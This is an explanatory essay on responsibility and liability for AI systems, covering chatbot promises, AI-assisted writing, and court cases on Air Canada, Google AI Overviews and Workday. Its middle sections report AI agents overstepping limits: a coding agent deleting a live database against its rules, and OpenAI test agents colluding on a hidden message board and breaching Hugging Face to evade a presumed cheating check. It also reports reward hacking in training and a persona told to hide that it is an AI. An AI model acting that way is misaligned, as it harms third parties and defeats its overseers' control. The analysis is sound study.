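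The exact figures depend on an automatic checker, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was stricter than the human annotators and also judged its own replies. If we count every doubtful case as a success, the small models still fail at least 31.5 percent of the time. About half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote. On requests taken from real commands to voice assistants, the small models failed about a quarter of the time.

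Telling the small models that they couldn't act between messages reduced their failure rate from 45.9 to 25 percent. It didn't help when they had a scheduler, because information about their limits didn't get them to use it. Stricter instructions to use the scheduler or admit that the task was impossible did reduce failures, but they also made the models refuse to set reminders they could have set. Checking each reply before the user saw it and having the model rewrite the bad ones worked better. The rewritten replies were more honest, but they still didn't set any reminders.

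We can see what is wrong with such a promise without settling whether a chatbot can be sincere. A person can sincerely promise to call tomorrow, not knowing that the phone line is down. But people usually know whether they will be around tomorrow, which is part of why we rely on their promises.

### When readers find out

In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, readers who didn't know AI had been used placed slightly more trust in writers who had used it. They could give the writer of a paragraph up to 20 pence, which the researchers would triple, in the hope of getting some back. Writers of AI-assisted paragraphs received about 1.6 pence more than the others. The difference was largest for the paragraphs in which the AI had most changed how the writer came across.

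People sometimes prefer writing generated by AI, but knowing that it came from AI can reverse this preference. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) studied replies to people who had described a difficult situation. AI replies made people feel more "heard" than human replies did, but people felt less heard if they believed that a reply came from AI. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) found a similar pattern in poetry. Non-expert readers couldn't reliably tell AI poems from poems by famous poets and rated the AI poems more highly, but they gave lower ratings when told that a poem came from AI.

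This could be simple prejudice, since the words are the same with or without the label. That suspicion is reasonable for the poems but less convincing for the condolences, because Tom wants to know that Nora sat down and thought about his father. Even a clumsy letter in her own words would be evidence of that, which a graceful one generated in ten seconds is not. If he values the letter less after learning how she wrote it, he is responding to a real difference in what he can learn from it about her.

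The same reasoning suggests that he should mind some kinds of help much less than others. If Nora spent an evening on the letter and used the LLM only to correct her spelling, the label "written with AI" would mislead him about her effort. A useful disclosure would specify what the LLM contributed.

### Ghostwriters, typewriters and the death of the author

People had help with their writing long before LLMs. Politicians employ speechwriters, editors rewrite novels, and etiquette books supply phrases for the bereaved. We don't call a condolence note insincere because its writer didn't invent the phrase "with deepest sympathy". Tools influence writing too. Yaghoobian (2025), in *The Writer In-between*, recalls that Nietzsche took up the typewriter when his sight was failing and remarked that "our writing tools are also working on our thoughts". A century later, the philosopher Jacques Derrida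 felt there was a kind of demon inside his Macintosh. Yaghoobian concludes that writers and their tools have always shaped each other, and that neither produces the writing alone.

This shows that writing was never free of outside influence, even before LLMs, but not that all influences are alike. A typewriter may have made Nietzsche's sentences shorter, but it couldn't suggest to him that the death penalty violates the American constitution. Speechwriters can make such suggestions, and audiences accept this because they know that politicians have speechwriters. People who receive personal letters don't yet assume that the sender had such help. If they come to assume it, Tom will no longer feel deceived about where Nora's words came from, but he will also learn less about her from them.

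A more radical reply comes from the French critic Roland Barthes, who announced the death of the author in 1967. He described a text as a fabric of quotations from across a culture, and held that its meaning comes together in the reader, not the writer. Text from an LLM fits this description almost literally. On Barthes's view, it makes no sense to dismiss a poem for lacking an author's intention, since we never needed one to read poems. But he was writing about literature, and Tom isn't looking for an interpretation of the letter. If it contains a promise to visit in May, he needs to know who made it.

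In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) argue that LLMs are not authors in the classical sense. Such an author deliberately aims at certain artistic effects and takes part voluntarily. They think LLMs do neither, because the models aren't conscious and can't choose not to act unless someone has told them they may. But LLMs improvise, which a puppet can't do, so Sun and Gualeni place them between a puppet and an actor, who follows a director but brings something of their own to the part. The exact position depends on how closely people direct the model. Sun and Gualeni mention that their chapter was itself written or edited with the help of AI.

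In one example, GPT-4 was instructed to play a human girl called Lily. When asked what she could see from her window, Lily described some old trees and a squirrel that acted as if it owned the place. The model was more than a puppet, because it added the squirrel without being instructed to.

The comparison with actors also helps explain sincerity. An actor who weeps at a stage funeral isn't lying, even if he feels nothing, because the audience knows it is watching a play. Sun and Gualeni likewise knew that Lily was a role, since they had created her. But they also instructed the model never to mention that it was an AI. A lonely stranger who met Lily online would have no way of knowing that she was a role, and for that person the squirrel would be part of a deception.

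## Who is morally responsible when an AI agent does what nobody asked for?

When Nora asks a chatbot for a letter, she gets roughly what she asked for, but AI agents sometimes do things that nobody requested. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database while working on something else. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. In both cases, people had set limits for the agents, and nobody wanted what happened.

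### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes how an AI agent deleted the live database of his company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. To do this, it used a token, a kind of password for programs, from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was stored on that volume.

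The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane, who believed the latest usable backup was three months old, spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

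Between them, Crane and Abdelwahab give a fairly clear picture of who did what:

- Who instructed the agent? PocketOS gave it the routine job, and nobody told it to delete anything. Its standing instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.
- Who permitted the deletion? PocketOS had stored a token that Crane created for managing web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
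- Who foresaw it? Nobody foresaw this particular deletion. But Railway knew that people sometimes delete things by mistake, because its website already gave them 48 hours to change their minds.
- Who could have stopped it? Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. Beforehand, PocketOS could have kept the token out of reach and a backup elsewhere, Cursor could have blocked the command instead of relying on written rules, and Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to commands from programs, as it has done since.

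The two accounts conflict on one important point. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make that option obvious.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list may not show why the agent acted, because an LLM can generate a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is correct. The rule it quoted was also about commands for managing code, so it covers a database only if read loosely.

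### A test that reached another company

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a particular weakness. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intruders but did not know whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several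 passwords and keys, but that there was no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents also downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that most were trying to find out how it was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected a scoring program to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked a company to get around this check, but OpenAI wasn't using one, and they could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

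OpenAI had far more warning than PocketOS did:

- Who instructed the agents? OpenAI set the tasks and told the agents to use only the specified weakness. Nobody at OpenAI told them to enter Hugging Face, although agents on the message board gave one another assignments to do so.
- Who permitted the intrusion? Nobody permitted it, but OpenAI chose to run the test with the filters off. It also gave the agents access to a shared store of software packages, which they used to send messages and reach the internet.
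- Who foresaw it? In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the store, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it.
- Who could have stopped it? OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any of these points. It took the store offline on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out once they were in, which it did on 13 July.

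Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when OpenAI resumed, it believed it had solved the problem, but the agents had a new message board within about a day.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that a person is to blame for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. By this standard, a driver who crashes because of a sudden stroke is not to blame, since they had no control over the car, and neither is a host who unknowingly serves nuts to an allergic guest in a cake that the baker had labelled nut-free.

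Ignorance is not always an excuse. If the host knew about the allergy and didn't bother to read the label, we blame her for not finding out. Aristotle similarly thought that people who do wrong while drunk are to blame, since they could have avoided getting drunk.

Whether someone meets these conditions depends on how we describe what they did. Crane had no control over which command the agent would issue, but PocketOS did control which passwords the agent could reach. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face, but they had seen agents exceed their limits three times in about six weeks.

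### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that our usual ways of assigning responsibility would fail for machines that learn. If an ordinary lift crashes, we blame the manufacturer for building it badly or the owner for neglecting it, or we conclude that it was an accident and nobody was at fault. Learning machines are different, according to an argument that goes roughly like this:

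1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its makers and operators can't predict that behaviour well enough.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does as a result of learning.

If an AI agent does what nobody asked for and the machine itself cannot be responsible, then nobody is. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. It differs from an ordinary accident because someone seems to be at fault. If an agent deletes a database against instructions, the owner looks for a culprit instead of putting the loss down to bad luck, as they would if lightning had destroyed it.

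The argument fits the OpenAI case well. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had increasingly learned, during training, to probe its surroundings for unintended ways to finish a task. Nobody had set out to teach it that. The argument fits the PocketOS case less well, because the numbers inside an LLM stay fixed once training ends. But neither Crane nor Anthropic could have predicted how this model would respond to this login problem with this token available. Abdelwahab says that such an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift.

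The first premise is the weak point because it requires too much prediction. If a zookeeper left a cage open and the tiger attacked someone, we would blame him. He only had to know that an open cage is dangerous, not whom the tiger would attack or whether it would attack anyone.

### Was anyone careless?

The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss at PocketOS partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to the live system. Crane's account differs slightly, since the agent was supposed to be working in the staging environment. But PocketOS did let it run commands where it could find a powerful token. The company also relied on backups that Railway kept in the same volume as the data, although Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

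Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is a good excuse only if PocketOS had no reason to check. None of the five changes Crane demands concerns his own company. He also lists earlier cases in which Cursor deleted people's files, including one in December 2025 that a member of Cursor's team publicly blamed on a critical bug. These cases count against Cursor, which kept selling the product as safe, but they were also a warning to its customers.

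Railway was arguably more careless than PocketOS. It had built a protection against accidental deletion but did not apply it to deletions requested by programs, even as it encouraged customers to connect AI agents to its service. Crane put off the question of what role Anthropic's model played. A developer that sells a model for this kind of work has a duty to its customers to try reasonably hard to make the model follow instructions, and to be honest about how often it doesn't. Neither account shows whether Anthropic failed in that duty.

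The case against OpenAI is stronger, because it knew more and controlled more. OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to a quicker response "with the benefit of hindsight". But it could have expected the agents to keep looking for weaknesses, even if it couldn't have predicted which one they would exploit next. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model despite many attempts, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

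OpenAI can reply that it has to run such tests to find out how dangerous its models are, and that it couldn't find this out with every safeguard switched on. That justifies turning off the filters against hacking, but it doesn't obviously justify replacing the instructions used in its products with sparse, general ones. After the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its public products could make the agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems during the test.

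Negligence therefore explains much of the blame in both cases, but perhaps not all of it. Many developers have probably left a token in the wrong file and suffered no harm. If PocketOS's mistake was no worse than theirs, it seems odd to blame the company much more because its agent happened to find the token. Philosophers call this moral luck, and it is just as puzzling when two drivers look at their phones and only one hits a child. AI agents can widen this existing gap between a small fault and a large harm.

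### When the company knew and its people didn't

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or understand how important it was, when testing resumed in July. An internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June, so it would be strange for the company to say it didn't know, even if each leader could truthfully say so.

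The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that organisations can be responsible, partly because of cases like this. One example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but it was hard to find individuals whose faults matched the scale of the disaster. Pettit thinks a company can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand what is at stake and has control over what it does. If we blamed only individuals, people could organise a company so that nobody was ever to blame.

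OpenAI seems to meet these conditions. It has procedures for gathering warnings and stopping tests, and it could have required someone to put the reports from May and June together before July. The staff who saw the message board in May may have had no authority to stop anything, and the leaders with that authority may not have heard about it. The fault lay largely in how the company passed information between them, which counts against the sceptical view that "OpenAI is to blame" is only a short way of blaming some of its staff.

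Pettit's reply works less well for the PocketOS case, because the failure involved PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway. No organisation was in charge of all four, so none had a duty to notice that a token from one, a command from another and a missing delay at a third could combine to erase a database.

### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers think Matthias discovered nothing new. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no "techno-responsibility gap", because our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with new technology. Besides blaming people, we expect explanations, apologies, repairs and changes for the future. Railway, for example, recovered the data and changed its system. OpenAI shut down the main model, published a long account of its failures and helped Hugging Face investigate.

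Tigard is right that such duties can exist without blame. If a child breaks a neighbour's window despite good supervision, the parents should still offer to pay for it. But these duties don't fully close Matthias's gap, which concerns blame. Someone who has lost a business may not be satisfied with an explanation and a refund from a company that did nothing wrong.

Others say that anyone who chooses to run an unpredictable machine accepts responsibility for whatever it does. This is convincing in the case of OpenAI, which ran agents of unusual ability because it didn't know what they could do. It is less convincing for a small firm that buys a popular product and follows the seller's advice. The firm accepts the risks it has reason to know about, which depend on what the seller has told it.

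A real responsibility gap would therefore exist only if everyone took reasonable care and an agent still did something terrible. That could happen, but neither PocketOS nor Hugging Face is an example. As people learn more about how agents fail, they will also find it harder to claim that they had no reason to expect such a failure.

### Keshet's case against blaming the machine

Matthias's gap would also disappear if the agent itself could be to blame. Keshet argues that it can't, because current LLMs and the systems built on them are the wrong kind of thing:

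1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, the kind of agency that involves taking on commitments.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. LLMs lack both intrinsic intentionality and this capacity, so they lack that free will.
5. Therefore, LLMs are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

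The conclusion follows from the first, second and fourth premises alone. The third explains how the argument relates to free will, and someone who disagrees with Keshet's account of free will can reject that premise without avoiding the conclusion.

Keshet supports the first premise by saying that we hold people responsible for actions they can answer for, justify or take back. Negligence is a difficult case, because someone who forgets about a token makes no commitment. Keshet could answer that this person can still make commitments and can own up to the mistake afterwards. The premise is more plausible if it requires the general ability to make commitments rather than a commitment behind each blameworthy act.

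The second premise is clearest in the case of a promise. Someone who promises to visit a friend in May understands that she is bound to go, and if she stays at home, she can recognise that she has broken her word. Keshet thinks this requires thoughts that have meaning for the person herself, however an observer interprets them. Interpretationists would reply that if the best way to explain a system's behaviour is to suppose that it has made and remembers a promise, there is no further fact about whether its thoughts have meaning "for it".

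Most of Keshet's paper defends the fourth premise. Besides the argument from symbol grounding, he argues that an LLM has no single point of view from which it could endorse or disown its output. He also warns against mistaking the random sampling of tokens for choice, since a random draw can't be attributed to anyone. He is right about this, but it doesn't show that LLMs never choose. Engineers can remove the randomness by setting the program always to take the most likely token, and whether the LLM chooses would still be in dispute.

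### What reinforcement learning changes

A bigger problem is that Keshet describes training as if it captured only statistical regularities in language. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts.

In one example from OpenAI's investigation, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up that gave it access to the original, and handed in a copy. The scoring program accepted the copy, so training strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI later found from its records that such cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the Hugging Face incident.

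This tendency developed because the model's own attempts had succeeded, not simply because it imitated human writing, so Keshet can't support his fourth premise by saying that LLMs only reproduce patterns of language. But he doesn't need that claim, because learning from success isn't the same as regarding an action as one's own. A rat that learns to press a lever for food also learns from its own attempts, and we don't hold it morally responsible for pressing the lever.

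If anything, reinforcement learning makes the developer more responsible. OpenAI chose the tasks and the scoring, and its procedure rewarded the cheating, even though nobody meant it to. The company says it is difficult at this scale to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. That may excuse individual errors, but it also means OpenAI knew its training would sometimes reward the wrong thing.

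### Could a machine keep a commitment?

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, a commitment is a state that guides later behaviour, persists despite reasons to back down and leads to an apology or an excuse if one fails to act on it. If an AI agent has a state that does all this, it has a commitment.

Functionalists might cite a case from the Hugging Face transcripts. Some agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own test results but give the others useful information. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off, and another urged it to keep its word. In its written reasoning, the reluctant agent weighed the working time it would lose against "continuity and fairness", and finished with "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it went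 through with the experiment.

Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but he overlooks that functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. His better example is a model that may generate text insisting that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and text justifying breaking them in another, without any ability to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but they can usually be embarrassed by it. Functionalists need to know whether a commitment lasts when the wording or setting changes, and one promise in one transcript can't show that.

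### Did the agents respond to reasons?

Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible even if everything they do has prior causes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose work Keshet cites, argue that responsibility depends on whether an action comes from a process that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The process must regularly recognise reasons, including moral ones, and be capable of acting on them. Someone who steals because he thinks it's worth it meets this test if a good enough reason could have stopped him, but someone acting from an irresistible compulsion doesn't.

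Keshet accepts this approach but says that LLMs don't recognise or weigh reasons, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. The evidence from July suggests that this claim needs qualification. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One called the activity malicious and refused to join in. Another decided against shutting down Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but continued with the attack. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative.

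These cases were rare. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack soon joined it. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it. These numbers are rough because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

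Fischer and Ravizza don't require people to act on moral reasons often, because then few wrongdoers could be blamed. An agent that recognises that an attack is wrong and carries on could therefore look more like a culpable human than like someone having a seizure. But their theory also requires the process behind an action to be the agent's own, which means that the agent has come to see itself as the source of its actions and as a fair target for praise and blame. Nothing in the transcripts shows that the agents see themselves this way. Several agents posted apologies on the message board after causing false alarms, but these may be a sign of such a self-view or may only follow the pattern of how people apologise for mistakes.

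So Keshet's conclusion is stronger than some of his reasons for it. LLMs can respond to reasons in a limited and unreliable way, but that isn't enough to make them fit for blame. Blaming a person can also lead her to feel guilty, make amends and behave better next time, whereas the PocketOS agent's list of the rules it had broken restored no data and didn't change Claude's weights. OpenAI locked away the model that led the attack, which was a sensible precaution, much like recalling a faulty car.

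Even if an AI agent could share the blame, its developer and deployer would not automatically be less to blame. A manager who gives a reckless employee the keys to a lorry is still at fault when the employee crashes.

### Who takes the impact?

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish noticed that organisations often blame someone anyway. In 2019 she introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person near an automated system who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming this person protects the technology and its makers.

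Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the surprised pilots stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and the automation handed over control when flying was especially difficult.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a recent study of people in a similar position at work. Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. All had regularly used an AI system that supports decisions for at least three months. The researchers found three arrangements:

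- As an assistant, the AI gives advice, and a professional such as a doctor makes the decision and answers for it.
- As an arbiter, the AI makes the decision, for example by refusing a loan, and the worker has to explain it to the customer.
- As a manager, the AI produces a schedule or an allocation of work, and anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so.

The arbiter arrangement comes closest to Elish's idea. One finance worker said that although the AI makes the decision, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Another complained that staff were told too little about how the AI reached its answers. If a customer had gone bankrupt because of a medical emergency, the worker might know this mattered but have no way to tell the system. The researchers call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, because workers have to answer for decisions they no longer make.

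Sixteen people chosen as contrasting cases can't show how common this is, and the researchers didn't interview the managers who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. But a multi-year study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which SmarterArticles also describes, found workers defending decisions an AI had made.

The on-call staff at OpenAI could easily become a crumple zone. Their advice on 27 June attracts attention because it is a single decision with a clear date, and it looks wrong in retrospect. The decisions to turn off the filters and let agents share a software store are harder to attribute to anyone. The on-call staff deserve some of the blame if they had the authority to stop the run and the information to see why they should, but much less if they knew only that an agent was behaving oddly in a hacking test.

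Like the loan officers, Crane had to face customers after a decision he hadn't made. But he had far more say than they did over which tools his company used, and the people at the rental counters on Saturday morning had no say.

Warnings against calling agents autonomous can make the problem of misplaced blame worse. In a September 2026 panel on AI governance, 72 percent of 29 experts agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One of them, Amit Shah, called that description "blame laundering with better vocabulary." Shah has a point, since a company can avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, but it can do so just as easily by blaming a junior employee whose name is on a form.

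### Responsibility along a chain

AI agents often work in chains, in which one system makes a plan, another gathers information and a third carries out the result. SmarterArticles reports that a paper in the journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the gradual loss of moral responsibility over the steps of such a workflow.

Suppose the agent planning the trip to Vienna misreads the date, a second agent finds a hotel for that date, and a third confirms the booking terms are acceptable. The traveller then sees a price within the budget and clicks "yes" to approve the payment. Each later step relies on the earlier one being correct, and the screen may not have shown the traveller the date.

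The agents in OpenAI's test formed much longer chains. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from this agent, directly or through others. An agent in the middle of a chain could treat a request as authorised because another agent had made it, although no human had approved any of the work.

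Several people can each be fully responsible for the same act, as when two people steal a piano together. But both thieves know what they are doing. In a long chain of contributors, each person may know little about the other steps and control only one of them, so the usual conditions for blame are weaker for everyone.

When no single step in a chain seems to carry much blame, the blame often belongs to the people or company that designed the chain. They may have decided, for example, that a traveller would see the price but not the date, or that hundreds of agents would share one store of software. A designer may not foresee any particular error, but can foresee that errors will pass unnoticed if nobody checks for them.

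*Behind the Paper*, a commentary on an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that accountability can weaken even when people are still present, because their roles and the limits of the system's authority have become unclear. The article proposes examining how much initiative the AI has, how far its decisions reach, who oversees it and who is responsible for the outcome. At PocketOS, the reach of the agent's decisions was the most obvious failure. Everyone there thought it was working on a test copy, but the token in the file gave it power over everything in the company's Railway account.

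## Who is legally liable for what an AI agent says or does?

Even if philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame for a harm, someone still has to bear the loss, if only the victim. Courts decide who, and so far they have done so for AI without settling what kind of thing an AI system is. They mostly look for the person or company behind the system and ask what that party was using it to do.

### A chatbot's promise

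Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but Air Canada's staff later told Moffatt the airline didn't accept late applications. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Moffatt claimed the fare difference of 880 Canadian dollars. The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which deals with small claims.

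Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Persuading the tribunal that the chatbot was its agent would not have helped the airline, because companies are normally liable for what their agents tell customers.

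The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq, this meant the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave out wrong information, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. The tribunal didn't expect customers to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $812.02. It apparently reached its decision without hearing evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it.

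The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is narrower than is often assumed. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless, though the tribunal also wrote that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care and that the error was one of the few that remained.

### Google's own words

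Google could rely less on that argument in Germany. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. According to The Decoder (2026), the court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two Munich publishers. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* reports that an overview described a company as "known" for shady business practices, warned of a supposed scam and gave users tips.

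Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that under German law a search engine that lists other people's pages is only indirectly liable, so it has to act only once someone has notified it of an obvious violation. But a court held Google directly liable for an AI overview, because an overview rearranges its sources into a new account and can contain claims that appear in none of them. Google introduced the system and controls its algorithms, so the court treated the overview's statements as Google's own.

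Google objected that users can check the sources. The court answered that an overview reads like a complete answer and carries no visible warning that it may be unreliable. German courts have been lenient with search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, but the court did not extend this leniency to overviews, since people can find their way around the internet using links alone. PPC Land mentions as a further reason that victims of a claim the machine had made up would have had no legal remedy if the court had treated overviews like search results, because no website had published the claim.

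The ruling therefore depends on the fact that LLMs produce sentences nobody has written, which also made them difficult to compare with libraries. Under American copyright law, a text that a machine generates by itself has no author. But the ruling shows that someone can be liable for a text without being its author in that sense, as a newspaper is for an anonymous letter it prints.

According to Security Management, the court also held that free-speech protection doesn't cover an overview, because it is the product of an algorithm and not a person's opinion. This is compatible with holding Google responsible for the statements as its own, though it may seem unfair that Google can't also defend them as its opinions. A food company is likewise responsible for what its machines put in a tin, even though the contents don't express the company's opinion.

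The ruling is only an interim injunction, and Google has said it will appeal. Violations carry fines of up to 250,000 euros each. Other German courts have reached similar conclusions under different laws, and Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to consider the issue in a case from Hamm.

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result in a case about ChatGPT. A journalist had asked the chatbot about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. The facts explain much of the difference. The journalist had chosen the prompt and realised within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and OpenAI had warned its users about errors. Google, by contrast, displayed its claims to people who had only searched for a publisher.

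In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number must be lower. Most errors are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier would welcome liability that forced Google to make such errors extremely rare. He proposes a general rule that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

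### The company as agent

"Agent" has a different meaning in law than in engineering or philosophy. A legal agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control, and both must agree to the arrangement. For example, an estate agent sells a house for its owner. Only persons, including companies, can be legal agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which American courts often rely on as a summary of the common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

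This meaning is central to Derek Mobley's February 2023 lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for managing staff and screening job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers who rejected him.

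American employment discrimination laws apply to employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it only sold software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that if Mobley's account was correct, employers had handed Workday the job of deciding whom to reject, which employers traditionally do themselves.

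Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and then excludes everyone over forty. The maker of the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The provider of the email service that delivers the rejections isn't the employer's agent either.

Lin concludes that Workday, the company, is plausibly the employers' agent, although she mentions "an automated agent" in passing. Reports of the case often get this wrong. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), for example, describes the theory as treating Workday's screening tool as the employers' agent. What the software does matters because it shows how much of the decision the employers gave to Workday, but the software itself has no legal duties and no money to pay damages.

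At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects every applicant who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination. This gap is easier to close than the one that worried Matthias, because the vendor is clearly to blame.

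Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally, because being aware of an unequal effect is not the same as wanting it. The remaining claims concern "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. Mobley therefore doesn't have to prove that any person or machine intended to discriminate.

### How much of the decision did employers hand over?

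*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends Lin's approach against the objection that an agent must be subject to the principal's control, while employers can't see how Workday's software scores applicants. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer can switch features off, overrule a result or cancel the contract. But a company can also stop using a spreadsheet, so control can't be what makes Workday an agent and the spreadsheet's maker only a supplier. The difference must lie in what Chang calls decisional weight, or how much of the decision the employer has handed over.

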